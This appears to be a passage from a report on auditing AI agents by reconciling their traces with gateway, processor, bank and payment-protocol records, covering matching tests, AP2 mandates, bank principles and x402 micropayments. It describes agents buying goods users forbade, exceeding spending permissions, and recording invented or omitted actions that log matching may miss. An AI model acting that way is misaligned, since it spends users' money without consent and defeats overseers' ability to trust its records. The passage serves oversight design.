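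Dai and colleagues also ran the logging proxy themselves, on a network with no other exit. A production gateway may handle only some of the agent's tools and lose entries during outages. If its log missed an action, the harness's accurate record of that action would look fabricated. The researchers assumed an honest operator and could check that assumption only against the model provider's copies. The provider returned all of the copies for the first 84 runs, but for later runs it returned only 192 of 268 for cline and 234 of 316 for opencode.

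None of these tests uses the log of an outside service. A mail service might replace a message's identifier, redirect the message to another recipient, or delete its own history after 30 days, and each would probably need its own exemption. We don't know how many alarms matching would raise on real logs, or how many real breaks the exemptions would hide.

The tests also did not cover delays. Every coding run finished within seven minutes, and the software compared complete files afterward, so it never had to distinguish late entries from lost ones. For a scheduled email or an approval that takes two days, the result would depend heavily on the matching window.

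Each run also had its own ledger, so the tests did not require working out which agent had sent a message. If five agents share an account, one agent's invented entry can match another's genuine action. All 35 reused texts passed even though the attacker could copy only from a single run, which suggests that this problem could be serious. Limiting each outside entry to one match would help only if the genuine action were in some agent's trace, because the genuine and invented entries could not then both match. If the other agent's trace had omitted the action, the invented entry would match the outside record, and neither the invention nor the omission would be detected.

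A firm could partly measure how well matching works on its own records. It could copy a month's trace, delete some known entries, invent others and alter a few recipients, then match the copy against the gateway's log using its usual rules. Someone who didn't write the rules should choose the changes, and the firm should decide its exemptions before the test. The share of planted changes that the rules catch would be specific to that firm's agents, gateway and delays. Repeating the test after each software update would show whether the rules still work.

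## What does reconciliation settle when the agent's action is itself a payment?

When an agent buys something, its trace and the gateway's log record the tool call, while a processor and a bank record the payment. These records are easier to compare than records of an email or a deleted row, because a payment has an amount and the bank keeps its own record of it.

### One purchase in four records

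In a hypothetical example, a hotel manager asks an agent to buy three dimmable bedside lamps for at most 250.00. The hotel pays its suppliers through a processor, which takes each day's total from the hotel's bank account.

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent trace | Tuesday 10:14:02, bought 3 × lamp L-20 for 240.00, order 2093, payment P-771 |
| Gateway log | Tuesday 10:14:03, bought 3 × lamp L-20 for 240.00, order 2093, payment P-771 |
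| Processor's report | Tuesday, P-771, lamp shop, 240.00, fee 0.50 |
| Bank statement | Wednesday, processor, −391.00 |

The bank debit also covers 150.00 for a laundry and a second fee of 0.50, which the processor's report itemises. All four records match, but lamp L-20 isn't dimmable.

If the hotel fills its ledger from the agent's trace, a bookkeeper can find several faults by comparing the ledger with the report and the bank statement, without any tool designed for agents.

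| What went wrong | What the bookkeeper finds |
|---|---|
| The agent retried after a timeout and paid twice | Two payments in the report, one in the ledger |
| The shop added 15.00 for delivery | 255.00 in the report, 240.00 in the ledger |
| The payment failed, but the agent recorded a purchase | A ledger entry that still has no payment when the window closes |
| A thief used the agent's payment login | A payment that isn't in the ledger |
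| The agent ordered the wrong lamp at the same price | Nothing |
| The agent had the lamps sent to another address | Nothing |

The bookkeeper misses the wrong lamp and the wrong address because neither changes the amount or the payee, and the bank doesn't record what the agent bought.

If accounting software fills the ledger from the processor's own list of payments instead, even the double payment goes unnoticed.

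The gateway's log does list the product, but comparing it with the trace doesn't reveal the wrong purchase either, because the agent recorded its order accurately.

### Did the customer authorise it?

Aashis Luitel describes such a case in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026). A user tells an agent to find a shirt under 30 dollars but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the task.

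Luitel traces the failure to the way programs get access to a user's accounts. The user may have approved the agent's access to the shop weeks earlier, and the shop accepts any order that comes with a valid access token. The instruction for today's task stays with the agent's provider, so the shop never sees it.

The bank usually knows even less. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (November 2026) noted that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. The word "authorised" is also ambiguous here, because in card payments it normally means that the customer's bank approved the charge. Mastercard likewise writes that a payment may be technically authorised while it remains unclear whether the agent did what the user intended.

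### Order, receipt and invoice

Accounts departments already have a method, called a three-way match, for checking whether a firm wanted what it is paying for. Before paying a supplier, they compare the purchase order (what the firm agreed to buy), the goods receipt (what arrived) and the invoice (what the supplier is charging).

Suppose the hotel orders 50 towels at 6.00 each.

| | Purchase order | Goods receipt | Invoice |
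|---|---|---|---|
| Towels | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| Price each | 6.00 | | 6.50 |
| Total | 300.00 | | 325.00 |

The hotel owes 46 × 6.00 = 276.00, so the invoice is 49.00 too high. If the hotel paid 325.00, the invoice, the ledger and the bank statement would agree.

As with clearing breaks, the work has to be divided. A manager approves the order, a storeroom worker counts the towels and the supplier sends the invoice.

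### Permission, action and effect

For an agent, this check would compare what someone permitted the agent to do, what the agent did, and what happened as a result. The permission corresponds to the purchase order. The trace and the gateway log show the action, and the shop's records and the delivered goods show the effect.

| Manager's permission | Agent's action | Effect | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
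| 3 dimmable lamps, at most 250.00 | Ordered 3 plain lamps for 240.00 | Shop sent 3 plain lamps and charged 240.00 | The agent exceeded its permission |
| The same | Ordered 3 dimmable lamps for 240.00 | Shop sent 3 plain lamps and charged 240.00 | The shop made a mistake |
| The same | Ordered 3 dimmable lamps for 240.00, twice | Shop sent 6 lamps and charged 480.00 | Each order fits the permission, but the two together don't |

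In all three cases the agent's record of its payments agrees with the bank's.

If P is the set of actions that the permission allows, a is the action and e is the effect, the check has two parts:

a ∈ P and e = a

The matching described so far tests only whether e = a. Checking whether a purchase was permitted takes more than an equality test, because a permission such as "at most 250.00" allows many different purchases. The software also has to keep track of earlier purchases, or it will accept the second order of lamps.

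The analogy with accounts payable is imperfect. In a three-way match, the outsider writes the invoice and the hotel's own staff record what arrived. With an agent, the hotel's own software records the action and the best evidence of its effect often comes from the outsider, so the hotel should still have someone count the lamps.

A three-way match normally happens before the firm pays, so a mismatch can stop the payment. An agent often pays at checkout, before anything has arrived. The firm can still compare the permission with the action before the agent pays, but only if software can read the permission. Like the grants in the email case, the permission should come from a system the agent doesn't control.

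### How Google's protocol records the instruction and the cart

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for its passwordless login standards. The protocol records permissions in signed documents called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account. An earlier version had intent, cart and payment mandates, which *Agents of Commerce* describes and some lawyers still refer to.

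AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the steps for a user who is present to approve the purchase:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant returns a signed checkout containing the details of the sale.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each includes a hash of the signed checkout.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen that must not be run by a language model, shows the drafts to the user. The user confirms with a fingerprint, for example, and the trusted surface signs the mandates.
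4. The agent sends the payment mandate to a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment.
6. The merchant's processor checks that the payment mandate belongs to this checkout.
7. The processor signs a payment receipt, and the merchant signs a checkout receipt with an order number. Each receipt includes the hash of its mandate.

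The hash of the checkout is the key that matches the payment to the cart. The wallet and the processor can use it without knowing what is in the cart, because the checkout mandate goes only to the merchant. This protects the user's privacy, but the bank still can't see what the user agreed to buy unless someone brings the checkout and payment mandates together.

If the user will be away, they sign "open" mandates that set limits, such as acceptable merchants and products, a price range, a total budget and an expiry time. The mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates for that purchase with its own key and sends them with the open ones. The merchant checks the products, and the wallet checks the price.

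Checking the products is itself a matching problem. Suppose an open mandate lists a bedside lamp, which may be L-30 or L-31, and a desk lamp, which must be L-30. The cart contains one of each model. If a program assigns the L-30 to the bedside line, only the L-31 is left for the desk line, and the program rejects a valid cart. The documentation suggests using maximum flow, a standard method, to look for an assignment that fills every line without using any item twice.

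With an open mandate that listed only L-30, the merchant would have had to reject the hotel's order for L-20. The protocol would then have prevented a mistake that none of the four records revealed.

### Evidence of what the user saw

In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hash of the checkout, verifies the mandates and checks that each receipt refers to the right mandate. If every check passes, the documents can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw", according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

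This doesn't prove that the user got what they asked for, because the agent drafts the mandates. The manager asked for dimmable lamps, but the specification's product limit is a list of product numbers. If the agent wrongly believes that L-20 is dimmable, it may put L-20 on the list. The manager may see only "Bedside lamp L-20" on the screen and sign. Every check then passes, and the evidence favours the agent, because the mandate doesn't include the manager's original request. The specification doesn't cover how an agent turns a request into a mandate.

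Three other features limit the evidence:

- In one arrangement, the signature comes from the agent provider's key and not from a key belonging to the user. The mandate then shows that the provider vouches for the user's consent, which is weaker evidence if the provider is a party to the dispute.
- One company may play several of the protocol's roles, or even all of them. The mandates and receipts would then come from a single writer.
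- The checkout receipt confirms the order and not the delivery.

The specification also doesn't set a retention period for the documents or define how to retrieve them. AP2 suggests that a future version could use the transaction ID to request a checkout mandate automatically.

A merchant that followed the protocol would have had to refuse the shirt order, because the user had signed no mandate for it. So the Fortune headline is too strong for that case when it says the protocol is "no help" when an agent "buys something you didn't approve". The criticism is fairer when an agent buys an unwanted item within limits the user did sign. A legal alert on Mondaq gives the example of a connecting flight that meets every condition the user set but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

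Luitel proposes that the provider keep the user's original words along with the limits derived from them, and that the user approve the limits before the agent starts. Under the limits for the shirt, the agent could search for 15 minutes but could not buy anything or give another agent the power to buy. An investigator could then compare the limits with the user's words and find any mistranslation. But nobody could list every condition in advance, and few travellers would think to specify the length of a connection.

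Citi's *Agentic Commerce A New Chapter for Instant Payments* is more optimistic, predicting that disputes over purchases customers had originally authorised will largely disappear once agents act on a verifiable record of the customer's intent. This seems plausible for customers who falsely deny having ordered something, but less likely for those like the hotel manager, who would accept that they signed but say they had asked for a different lamp. Who bears the loss depends on the payment method. Mondaq reports that under American rules for electronic transfers, a consumer who gave an agent payment credentials is presumed to have authorised what it did, even if it exceeded its instructions.

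### What banks and card networks want recorded

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*. The banks want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do, what authority the customer granted, and what happened before and after payment, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). That is close to a record of permission, action and effect.

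InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026) explains that the banks would use the record to investigate fraud, recover money and settle disputes. They also want liability to depend on where an error entered the process. That would favour the banks whenever the agent's provider made the mistake, but it is also a reasonable way to give each party a motive to keep good records. The banks object in their paper that current dispute procedures "do not involve all relevant parties", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026).

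Another of the paper's concerns is harder to settle with these records. An agent might favour one product because the agent's provider earns a higher commission on it, or spends less on computing when the agent searches less. The purchase could still fall within every limit the customer set. The banks therefore want providers to explain how agents decide and to disclose sponsored options.

The paper calls for a record that runs from instruction to outcome, which could conflict with its requirement that each company see only the data it needs. AP2 shows one possible compromise, in which each company holds its own part of the record and a shared hash links the parts.

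The banks' principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The Paypers' *Six global banks publish agentic commerce principles* reports that the group plans a further paper on how to apply them.

Visa can be more forceful because it can fine companies that use its network. According to Mondaq, Visa requires the provider of an agent that makes payments to register with the network, verify and authenticate the user's instruction, enforce limits that match what the user delegated, and preserve the records. These requirements mostly concern the permission and the action. A provider that meets them can probably avoid Visa's fines, but a customer can still claim that the agent exceeded its authority.

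The alert advises providers to record what the customer reviewed, when, and under what conditions, because a ticked box or a voice prompt isn't enough. A separate article on Mondaq suggests testing whether the company can authenticate its records, link them to one transaction and produce them on request. When an agent buys for a firm, its permission may also include terms that nobody repeats for each purchase. Visa's *AI agents and security* gives the examples of an agent bypassing negotiated supplier prices or missing a bundled discount.

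### Thousands of payments too small to check

Some agents pay other software directly, for instance a fraction of a cent for each item of data. One protocol for this is x402, named after HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". A server replies to a request with a price, and the agent sends the request again with a payment attached.

PYMNTS expects firms to want such payments settled in batches, with daily files and spending limits that fit their existing budgeting and reconciliation. A hypothetical example shows why. An agent looks up 50,000 company addresses in a day at 0.002 each, for a total of 100.00. If one payment in a thousand has no match, the firm has 50 breaks worth 0.10 in total. A clerk who spent two minutes on each would need an hour and 40 minutes.

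With a daily file, the seller lists the 50,000 lookups with their count and total, and collects 100.00 once. The firm's software can still match every line, but a person looks only if the total is off by more than a small amount. Every line has the same price, so the software needs an identifier for each lookup to tell them apart. The seller has to trust the firm to pay for a day's lookups, which it would not have to do if the firm paid at each request.

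The file can also show whether the firm got what it paid for. If the gateway logged usable replies to only 49,200 of the lookups, the firm paid 1.60 for the other 800. It can claim the money back if failed requests are free under its agreement with the seller.

The spending limit has to be in the gateway or the wallet, where software can refuse the next payment. At 100 lookups a second, an agent stuck in a loop would spend 17,280 by the time a full day's file arrived.

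A small difference can also be misleading. One of the 50 unmatched lookups might have sent a customer's name and home address to a seller the firm had never approved, but it would appear in the file only as a difference of 0.002.
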